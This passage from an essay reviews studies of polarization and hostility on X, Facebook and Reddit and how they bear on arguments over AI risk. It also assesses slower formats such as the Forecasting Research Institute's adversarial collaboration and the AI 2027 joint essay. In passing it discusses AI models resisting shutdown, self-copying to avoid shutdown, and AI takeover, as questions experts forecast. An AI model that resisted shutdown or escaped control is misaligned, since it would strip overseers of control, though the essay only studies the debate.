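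Research on Facebook has found similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources in 23,377 people's feeds by about a third during the 2020 election. Participants saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side, but none of eight attitude measures, including dislike of opponents and belief in false claims, changed detectably.

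Switching to the "Following" tab won't remove the accounts that the algorithm introduced to an AI researcher's feed. The results also show that a feed can change people's opinions without making them hate anyone. If something similar happens with AI, readers could come to think that a lab is reckless, or that a shutdown test was rigged, because a few activists kept appearing in their feeds and not because they had heard a better argument. X has replaced its ranking system since these studies, so the slant that Gauthier and colleagues found may no longer exist.

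### Following the other side

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested whether hearing from political opponents reduces polarization. In October 2017 they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and advocacy groups on the other side, though participants did not know this when they agreed.

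Republicans became more conservative, and Democrats became very slightly more liberal, though the change among Democrats was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers measured both changes on a seven-point scale built from ten policy questions. The estimate for Republicans depends on which of them are included.

| Republicans | Number | Shift in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
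| Everyone offered the account | 316 | 0.12 |
| Followed it all month | 181 | 0.19 |
| Answered some weekly questions about its posts correctly | 121 | 0.31 |
| Answered all of them correctly | 53 | 0.60 |

Much of the apparent link between reading opponents more closely and recoiling from them more comes from the statistical method. It assumes that the account affected only the people in a given row, so it divides roughly the same total shift among fewer and fewer people. The figure of 0.12 doesn't depend on that assumption and is the safest to quote.

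*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-month Facebook experiment in which people who saw news from the opposing side came to dislike that side less. This doesn't strictly contradict Bail's experiment, which measured policy opinions rather than dislike. The material also differed, since the Facebook study used news outlets, while many of the accounts that the Twitter bots drew on belonged to politicians and commentators, who often write for people who already agree with them. Bail and colleagues suspect that a dislike of elites may have made the reaction in their experiment worse.

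For AI, this suggests that it matters which opponents someone follows and what they post. A skeptic who gets links to experiments from a safety researcher is in roughly the position of the Facebook study's participants, while one who gets a stream of posts mocking skeptics is closer to the position of Bail's. No one in either study had a conversation with an opponent, so neither study tests the exchange of reasons that Mercier and Sperber thought would improve people's thinking.

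In *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies*, Hanley and Durumeric (2025) analyzed 89.6 million tweets that 43,151 American accounts posted in 2022. They found that Twitter users who engaged with more varied political views posted more toxic tweets, while users' own place on the political spectrum made little difference. The best predictor of a user's toxicity was the toxicity of the accounts they interacted with. These correlations don't show whether contact with opponents makes people rude or rude people seek out opponents, but in either case someone who crosses between camps on Twitter should expect rudeness.

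### A forecast about Arctic ice

The experiment most relevant to a technical dispute involved no arguing. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018), in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, showed people a NASA graph of average monthly Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2013 and asked them to forecast the amount in 2025. The line zigzags downward over the decades, but its last point is higher than the one before, as PBS's *How seeing a political logo can impair your understanding of facts* explains. A reader who focuses on that final rise may conclude that the ice is recovering. The researchers counted a forecast as correct if it was lower than the last point.

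Researchers recruited 2,400 people online, half of them conservative and half liberal, and paid them more for more accurate answers. The main experiment placed participants in networks of 20 conservatives and 20 liberals, with each person connected to four others. Everyone first answered alone, then had two chances to revise, each time after seeing the average answer of their four connections. Control groups had the same chances to revise but saw nobody else's answer.

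The networks came in three versions. In the first, participants saw only the average. In the second, they saw the same average with the Democratic donkey and the Republican elephant at the bottom of the screen. In the third, they saw whether each of their connections was liberal or conservative.

At the start, about 61% of conservatives and 74% of liberals got the direction right. Sloane reports in *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?* that in the networks without political cues, those figures rose to 88% and 86%, and the gap between the sides disappeared. When party symbols were on screen, seeing other people's answers no longer helped. Damon Centola told Sloane that the benefit vanished with "the mere suggestion of political party".

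Mixed networks seem to have helped conservatives in particular. In five additional conservative-only networks, about 71% ended with the right answer, compared with 88% in the mixed ones. Liberals did equally well in mixed and liberal-only networks.

This experiment is closer to a dispute about AI than Bail's. Bail and colleagues asked about policies, on which there is often no right answer, and the posts they used differed from a participant's usual reading in tone, subject and author all at once. The Arctic question was a forecast from evidence, and Koçak and colleagues found that forecasts are one of the main sources of disagreement about existential risk. Participants could send only numbers, so they could not insult each other. The networks differed only in whether they showed party symbols, so if people learned less with the symbols on screen, the reminder of politics was the cause.

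The symbols carried no information about who had given which answer, so they gave participants no new reason to distrust their connections. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, by contrast, simulated researchers distrust people whose opinions are far from their own. The pictures may just have reminded participants which side they were on. Readers on X get far stronger reminders, since the result of a shutdown test appears with the poster's name, often an employer, and sometimes a camp label such as "e/acc" in the profile.

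### How fragile the Arctic result is

The finding looks less dramatic in the researchers' supplementary data than the donkey and elephant story suggests. They checked whether people got the direction right and also measured how far each forecast was from NASA's projection of about 4 million square kilometers. The table gives the average reduction in conservatives' error.

| What conservatives saw while revising | Reduction in error (million square km) |
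|---|---|
| No one else's answer | 0.33 |
| Average answer only | 0.57 |
| Average answer and party symbols | 0.56 |
| Average answer and connections' politics | 0.57 |

The improvements in the three kinds of network were almost identical. The researchers point out that only the improvement without political cues was reliably larger than the control group's, but it just passed a statistical threshold that the other two missed. By this measure, there is no sign that the symbols did harm. Liberals who saw their connections' politics even improved more than liberals who saw only the average.

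A follow-up with 677 people had a similar weakness. Participants saw four individual answers, with or without a political label beside each. The two conservative answers were real mistakes by earlier participants. The researchers made up the two liberal answers, placing them equally far from the graph's last point but in the right direction. Liberals improved with or without the labels, while conservatives improved reliably only without them.

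The experiment also used only one graph, which the researchers chose because people were known to misread it, and they could not identify any lasting effect on participants' beliefs about the climate. It is reasonable to conclude that camp labels can stop people from learning from one another about a factual question. It is unclear how often this happens or how much learning is lost.

### Hostility in AI communities on Reddit

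*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence on how people treat each other when they discuss AI. It studied 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities. Four were general communities about AI, such as r/OpenAI, and the other 21 existed to attack AI, defend it or argue about it. The researchers removed deleted and nearly empty posts and had a language model label the rest, after checking the model against 766 posts that people had labeled. They counted a post as toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion.

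By that standard, 30.0% of posts in the polarized communities were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. In pro-AI communities, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI, and in anti-AI communities, 46.5% attacked people who support it. In the general communities, about two-thirds of toxic posts attacked AI systems and companies.

These figures are of little use for judging arguments over AI risk, because most of the polarized communities are about AI-generated art and "slop", such as r/ArtistHate and r/DefendingAIArt. People there argue about whether companies may train models on artists' work without consent, whether the results count as art, and who will lose their income. Those are largely disputes about values and interests, while disputes about existential risk are mainly about forecasts and causal claims. r/AIDangers, whose name suggests a closer link to AI risk,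 supplied only about 2% of the polarized posts the researchers analyzed.

Critics of AI also disagree about whether it could be catastrophic. Someone who thinks AI produces only slop may well doubt that it could threaten humanity. Safety researchers worry because they expect the technology to become extremely capable, and many of them use it every day. An illustrator who boycotts image generators and a researcher who fears superintelligence might both want AI companies to slow down but disagree about almost everything these systems can do.

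The comparison is more useful as evidence about platforms. All 25 communities used the same site, with the same buttons and voting, yet one group was nearly seven times as toxic as the other. In March 2025, a controversy over AI-generated images more than doubled the number of posts in the polarized communities, but the share of toxic posts barely changed. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that each political community on Reddit keeps its own norms of behavior. A board for fighting will attract people who want to fight, so the study can't separate the effect of the norms from the effect of who joins. But the results do count against the idea that a platform's design determines how people on it behave. The researchers labeled only the posts that start discussions, not the comments. If Reddit resembles Twitter, where most of the abuse was in replies, actual hostility may be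 higher in both groups.

### From ordinary partisans to AI experts

These results probably apply better to people who read arguments about AI than to the experts who make them. Most onlookers, like the participants, have some interest in the subject, no special training, and no practical way to check a claim about a model. If hostile posts can make such people feel two degrees colder toward the other party in a week, dunks on "doomers" may well have a similar small effect.

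Even for onlookers, though, political parties differ from the camps in the AI debate. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people who called themselves Democrats or Republicans, an identity many Americans have held since childhood. The AI camps are only a few years old in their present form, there are more than two of them, and plenty of people fit more than one. A label like "accelerationist" may provoke less loyalty than "Democrat" or "Republican". For some experts it could provoke more, because their salary, colleagues and reputation may all depend on which side they are on.

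Experts also know more, but it isn't obvious that this protects them. Participants in the Arctic study had the evidence in front of them, yet a quarter of the liberals and well over a third of the conservatives misread it at first. A machine learning researcher would be much better at reading a graph of test results. But no graph can yet settle the claims that divide AI experts most, such as whether progress will be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up.

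Loyalty is also hard to tell apart from honest disagreement. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, object that researchers who blame partisanship for disbelief in climate change often forget that partisans also start out with different beliefs about the world. A person who doubts a new study may be protecting their side, or may have had other reasons to expect a different result. The Arctic experiment partly avoids this objection because chance decided who saw the party symbols, but someone watching experts argue on X has no random assignment to help separate loyalty from honest disagreement.

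Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain kind of model tends to resist shutdown, and a safety researcher thinks the chance is 80%. Both read about a test whose result is three times as likely if the model has that tendency than if it doesn't, and both trust the test completely. The skeptic should move to about 14% and the researcher to about 92%. The gap between them has grown from 75 points to about 79, and the skeptic still thinks the claim is probably false. The researcher's followers might see this as stubbornness, even though the skeptic updated correctly on the evidence.

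The biggest difference is that the experts write the posts. These experiments almost entirely measure how a feed affects its readers, while the harshest critics of X worry about how years of posting affect a researcher's own thinking. Milli and colleagues raise the related possibility that authors learn to write whatever the ranking rewards. That would make the chronological feed more hostile too, so comparing the two feeds would understate the algorithm's effect. Piccardi and colleagues found no reliable difference between groups in how many posts and replies participants wrote, but those counts don't show whether people had started to write differently, and a week is a short time to form a habit.

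## Whether slower formats do better

Some people think that X is useful for finding opponents and spreading finished work, but that the arguing should happen in a slower format. Alexander and Pinker did roughly this in 2026, when a challenge on X led them to exchange long essays.

This third view assumes that slower formats avoid the problems critics see on X. If people still keep their opinions after arguing for weeks in private, with a moderator and no followers watching, then X can't be the main reason people keep their opinions when they argue there. Since 2023, people who disagree about AI risk have tried several slower formats.

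### Eight weeks of paid argument

The most thorough attempt was an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The worried group consisted of safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded the project and suggested many of the worried participants.

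The institute paid participants by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. Moderators led about 35 of these calls, in which each person had to summarize the other's view before the pair looked for cruxes. Moderators also stepped in a few times when forum discussions turned combative.

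Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates and none raised them, but mostly not because of the skeptics. Three credited how governments and the public had responded to AI since GPT-4 came out. One had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", and another gave no reason. Only one cited something they might have learned from a skeptic, a better understanding of how often other species had survived the arrival of humans.

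Misunderstanding does not explain the result. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other group had written about itself. The skeptics left out one of their opponents' points, that survival would require many things to go right. But they understood the arguments about instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment, and still put the risk at around 0.1%. This counts against Field's suggestion that skepticism may come mainly from unfamiliarity with safety research.

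Fear of embarrassment is also a weak explanation for why participants changed their estimates very little. They had almost no audience, and Rosenberg and colleagues gave them aliases in the published report, so nobody risked public ridicule for changing an estimate.

The skeptics were unusually hard to persuade, though, because the institute had found them through an earlier tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters in that tournament spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views. The institute then picked skeptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. This probably excluded many people who could be persuaded, because their estimates had already risen above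 1% or had never been below it.

### Why the cruxes explained so little

Participants and staff proposed about 250 cruxes, looking for questions that events would answer by 2030 and that would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether the evaluation group METR or a similar one would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said such a demonstration would worry them. The worried group would become less worried if no such ability appeared after years of progress.

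Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

To see why the figure is so low, suppose a worried researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that METR will find the ability by 2030, and a skeptic thinks the chance is 10%.

| | Worried researcher's estimate of catastrophe | Skeptic's estimate | Gap |
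|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If METR finds the ability | 40% | 5.5% | 34.5 points |
| If it does not | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |

If the real chance is 30%, halfway between their guesses, the expected gap is 0.3 × 34.5 + 0.7 × 9.5 = 17 points, so the answer should bring them seven points closer. The gap is expected to narrow only because they disagree about what METR will find. If both had put the chance at 30%, their current estimates would have to be 19% and 2%, already 17 points apart, and the answer would not be expected to bring them closer.

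Unless the two people swap positions, a question can be expected to bring them closer together only if they now disagree about its answer. In the earlier tournament, specialists and superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argues similarly that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, people would already disagree less.

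The 5% figure also depends on a narrow definition of a crux. The project weighted each event by how likely it was, so an event that would completely change someone's mind counted for little if that person thought it improbable. By the ordinary definition, the participants found several good cruxes, mostly about the more distant future. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for skeptics and 88% for the worried. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, while the median skeptic said 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. This fits Koçak and colleagues' finding that forecasts and causal claims divide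 people most.

Some popular subjects of public argument turned out to be weak cruxes, including AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its progress. People can argue accurately about whether a new model is impressive without addressing why they disagree about catastrophe. One of the stronger cruxes was whether participants' own peers would change their minds. Participants in both groups would learn a lot from seeing this happen, probably because they would assume those peers had seen important new evidence.

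### Who forecast better

*Assessing near-term accuracy*, the institute's follow-up to the earlier tournament, covers 38 short-term forecasting questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well, and both underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Neither group's record is therefore a reason to defer to its forecasts for 2100. The superforecasters, who were more skeptical of AI risk, made the larger mistake about the olympiad, but a person can badly underestimate how fast AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

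Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have persuaded more people. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had worked on 13 such projects. About 34% reported that someone had updated their views, 24% said nobody had, and the rest gave more complicated answers. Almost all said they would do it again, but none said the results had favored their opponent. The sample includes only people whose projects were finished or nearly finished, and Tetlock also co-wrote the study of AI risk. Scholars in these projects could usually test their rival predictions with an experiment, which isn't possible for predictions about 2100.

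### Two rival forecasts and a joint essay

The *AI 2027* team tried something less formal with two of their best-known critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The two teams debated in public and talked at conferences. In July, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

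Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who was also there, then drafted a statement from his conversations with both teams, and they rewrote it until it represented them all. They published it that November as Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It turns on the idea of "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper. The essay lists 11 points of agreement, six of them about AI itself:

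- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists.
- Strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade.
- AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
- It may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
- Nobody has solved alignment.

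The other five concern what people should do. Both teams want to keep today's AI from controlling critical systems, require transparency and outside audits, build expertise in government, encourage the use of AI across the economy, and watch for any company rapidly improving its AI in secret.

They still disagree about what happens later.

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Authors of *AI as Normal Technology* |
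|---|---|---|
| What happens once AI can do AI research? | Progress speeds up dramatically | Other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, hold it back |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence that AI will soon automate AI research | Not that AI can do the job; people will outperform it at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| Can people control AI without solving alignment? | Not once it is far more capable than they are | Other safeguards will help |
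| When will strong AGI arrive? | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon |

A crux is easy to find here. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The essay also shows some change in the forecasts, whose three medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031 in April. The authors credit events and a better forecasting model for the change, not their opponents, as was the case with Kokotajlo's revision on X.

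Both teams predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own. That is hard to reconcile with an OpenAI model solving the Navier–Stokes problem less than a year after the essay appeared. Both sides underestimated AI here and in the institute's tournament, although readers may take agreement between opponents as a sign that a claim is likely to be right.

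### Talking past each other on stage

Live debates are much quicker, but the debaters have less time to work out what they disagree about. At the Munk debate in June 2023, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. A safety researcher who agreed with Tegmark and Bengio later listed five ways the two sides had talked past each other.

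One disagreement in the debate was about whether an estimate of the risk should take into account people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe. LeCun suggested that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. Suppose everyone on stage agreed that AI would have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody tried to prevent it, and that prevention would fail one time in 20. A debater who left out prevention could call the risk 40% and one who included it could call it 2%, even though they agreed on both assumptions.

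The debaters also drifted from whether AI is dangerous to when dangerous AI would arrive, and to whether today's language models could become that powerful. The researcher objected that a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123 would still be an existential threat. The researcher criticized allies too, saying Bengio had come close to conceding that anyone who worries about AI must expect it to become dangerous within 20 years. Other digressions were about which policies would be good and whether AI's present harms deserved more attention. Each side also chose its words partly to make its own camp sound appealing.

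The same researcher then proposed some cruxes. LeCun thinks he knows roughly how to make a human-level AI obey people. If he came to doubt that, he would also have to doubt that good AI systems will stop bad ones, because there might not be any good ones. For Mitchell, the cruxes included whether anyone can be 99% sure that dangerous AI is more than 30 years away, and whether people need a tested mathematical model before they take a danger seriously. The researcher argued that people would not wait for such a model if astronomers saw a fleet of alien ships approaching. These suggestions are useful, but an onlooker who favors one side had to work them out afterward.

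### The same man on Twitter and in conversation

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, helped start effective accelerationism on Twitter under the name Beff Jezos. A quarrel there led to a debate in early 2024 with Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company. They talked for more than two hours, and the moderator rarely intervened.

A blogger who sided with Leahy on most points took detailed notes and thought Verdon behaved like three different people. One conceded reasonable points, asked Leahy excellent questions and shared much of his view of how the world works. Another kept switching between modest claims and sweeping ones. The third, who insulted people and constantly posted memes, appeared only on Twitter.

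Conversation made it easier to deal with switching between claims, because each man could accuse the other of a "bait and switch" and ask which claim he was defending. Someone answering a post can instead pick whichever version of a claim is easier to ridicule. Leahy also noticed during the debate how much the two men agreed on.

The improvement did not last once Verdon was back on Twitter, where he accused Leahy of grandstanding and of having called for violence. According to the blogger's transcript, Leahy had been explaining that laws ultimately rest on the state's use of force. The blogger thought Leahy had phrased this carelessly but had not threatened anyone. The blogger was hardly neutral and this is a single case, but it is useful because Verdon discussed the same subject in both places. LeCun's record shows a similar contrast between Facebook and X.

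### What audiences learn from one speaker or two

Even a debate that persuades neither speaker might help the audience. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke about the book at Harvard. He gave a 13-minute talk, then spent 35 minutes answering counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

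| Prior familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Self-described experts | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their views most, which suggests that the Forecasting Research Institute might have seen more updating if it had recruited people with less settled views. The table cannot show whether the newcomers' views became more accurate. Soares helped write the study, it had no comparison group, and a persuasive skeptic might have shifted the same newcomers' views the other way.

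Kestin and Soares interpret the audience's increased confidence as a sign of greater clarity. It could equally mean that people became surer of a view after hearing one person defend it for an hour. The survey didn't test whether listeners could explain the skeptics' case better.

People may judge disputed claims more reliably after hearing two opponents than after hearing one adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about Covid after hearing either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser. After a debate, people's confidence moved about 15 points toward the right answer, whether or not they began skeptical of mainstream views. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better than that of people who heard the adviser, even though they switched answers less often (24% to 28% of the time, against 35% to 38%), so more changes of mind do not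 necessarily mean more learning. The researchers could score these judgments because they knew the right answers about Covid, but nobody can yet score an audience's judgments about whether AI will cause human extinction.

### Help from a third party

A third party can also look for common ground. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that leaves people meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to build that way of life. Yuan (2026), in a note of the same title introducing a Chinese version of the paper, highlights its claim that the United States and China both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed".

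Governments could cooperate on this basis without first agreeing about how dangerous AI is. But the two goals do little to settle a technical disagreement. An accelerationist and a safety researcher could endorse both goals, much as Altman and Amodei both endorsed human control, and still disagree about whether a particular system threatens those goals.

On X, the third party is often the chatbot Grok. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examined 100 replies that corrected false claims about subjects such as vaccines and elections. In 50 of them, people made the correction themselves, and 36 of those replies drew at least one personal attack within a day. In the other 50, people quoted Grok or asked it whether the claim was true, and none did.

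The way Caramancion chose the corrections may explain part of this large difference. He included only corrections that had received at least one reply. A person who asks Grok a question usually gets an answer from Grok, which may have counted as that reply. If so, some of the Grok corrections may have had no human response, while a correction in a person's own words usually needed one to be included. Asking a question may also sound less confrontational than telling someone they are wrong.

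The study did not measure whether Grok was right or whether anyone believed it. Other experiments suggest that chatbots may persuade people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further toward its position, though this was only a correlation. But *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that a chatbot's arguments also persuaded people who thought it was human, so its evidence may matter more than the fact that it is a machine.

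Grok would be less useful in arguments about AI risk because most claims about superintelligence are unsettled, whereas fact-checkers had already settled the claims in Caramancion's study. Grok also belongs to a company that builds advanced AI. Consulting Grok did not help Hadfield-Menell and Habryka settle their dispute.

### Comparing the formats

The table applies the four tests to each format.

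| Format | Could a reader name a crux? | Were errors corrected? | Did anyone update? | Did onlookers understand more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration | Yes, mostly about the distant future | Each side had to summarize the other | A little, mainly because of the news | Not measured |
| Joint essay | Yes, whether self-improving AI would hit other bottlenecks | Each side could reject a misstatement of its view | Yes, because of events and better modeling | Not measured |
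| Live debate | At the Munk debate, only with help afterward | Leahy and Verdon could challenge shifting claims | No clear case | Not measured |
| Correction through Grok | No | That was the aim, but nobody checked its accuracy | Not measured | Not measured |

The slower formats did best at getting people to describe their opponents accurately. Hadfield-Menell complained that people had misread his work for ten years, and a rule requiring critics to first summarize it to his satisfaction might have quickly ended that part of the dispute. So it is fair to blame X for some of the caricature, but much less fair to blame it for the continuing disagreement between safety researchers and skeptics, who still disagreed after eight weeks of careful conversation.

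Accuracy took a lot of time. Going by the medians, the institute's participants spent roughly 1,200 hours on the project, not counting staff time. The joint essay took six busy people a workshop, many conversations and several rewrites. A post takes a few minutes, and Coxon's reached far more people than the 180 or so who attended the Harvard event. Researchers who write a careful report still need somewhere to publicize it, and in AI that is usually X.

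Slower formats also differ in who takes part. The institute looked for people who seemed collaborative, and the scholars Isch and colleagues heard from advised choosing adversaries carefully. These projects therefore differ in tone from X partly because they leave out people who would rather fight. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI* proposes pairing a leading safety researcher with someone who thinks the risk is small. The joint essay came close to that, but its authors already wanted to find out where they agreed.
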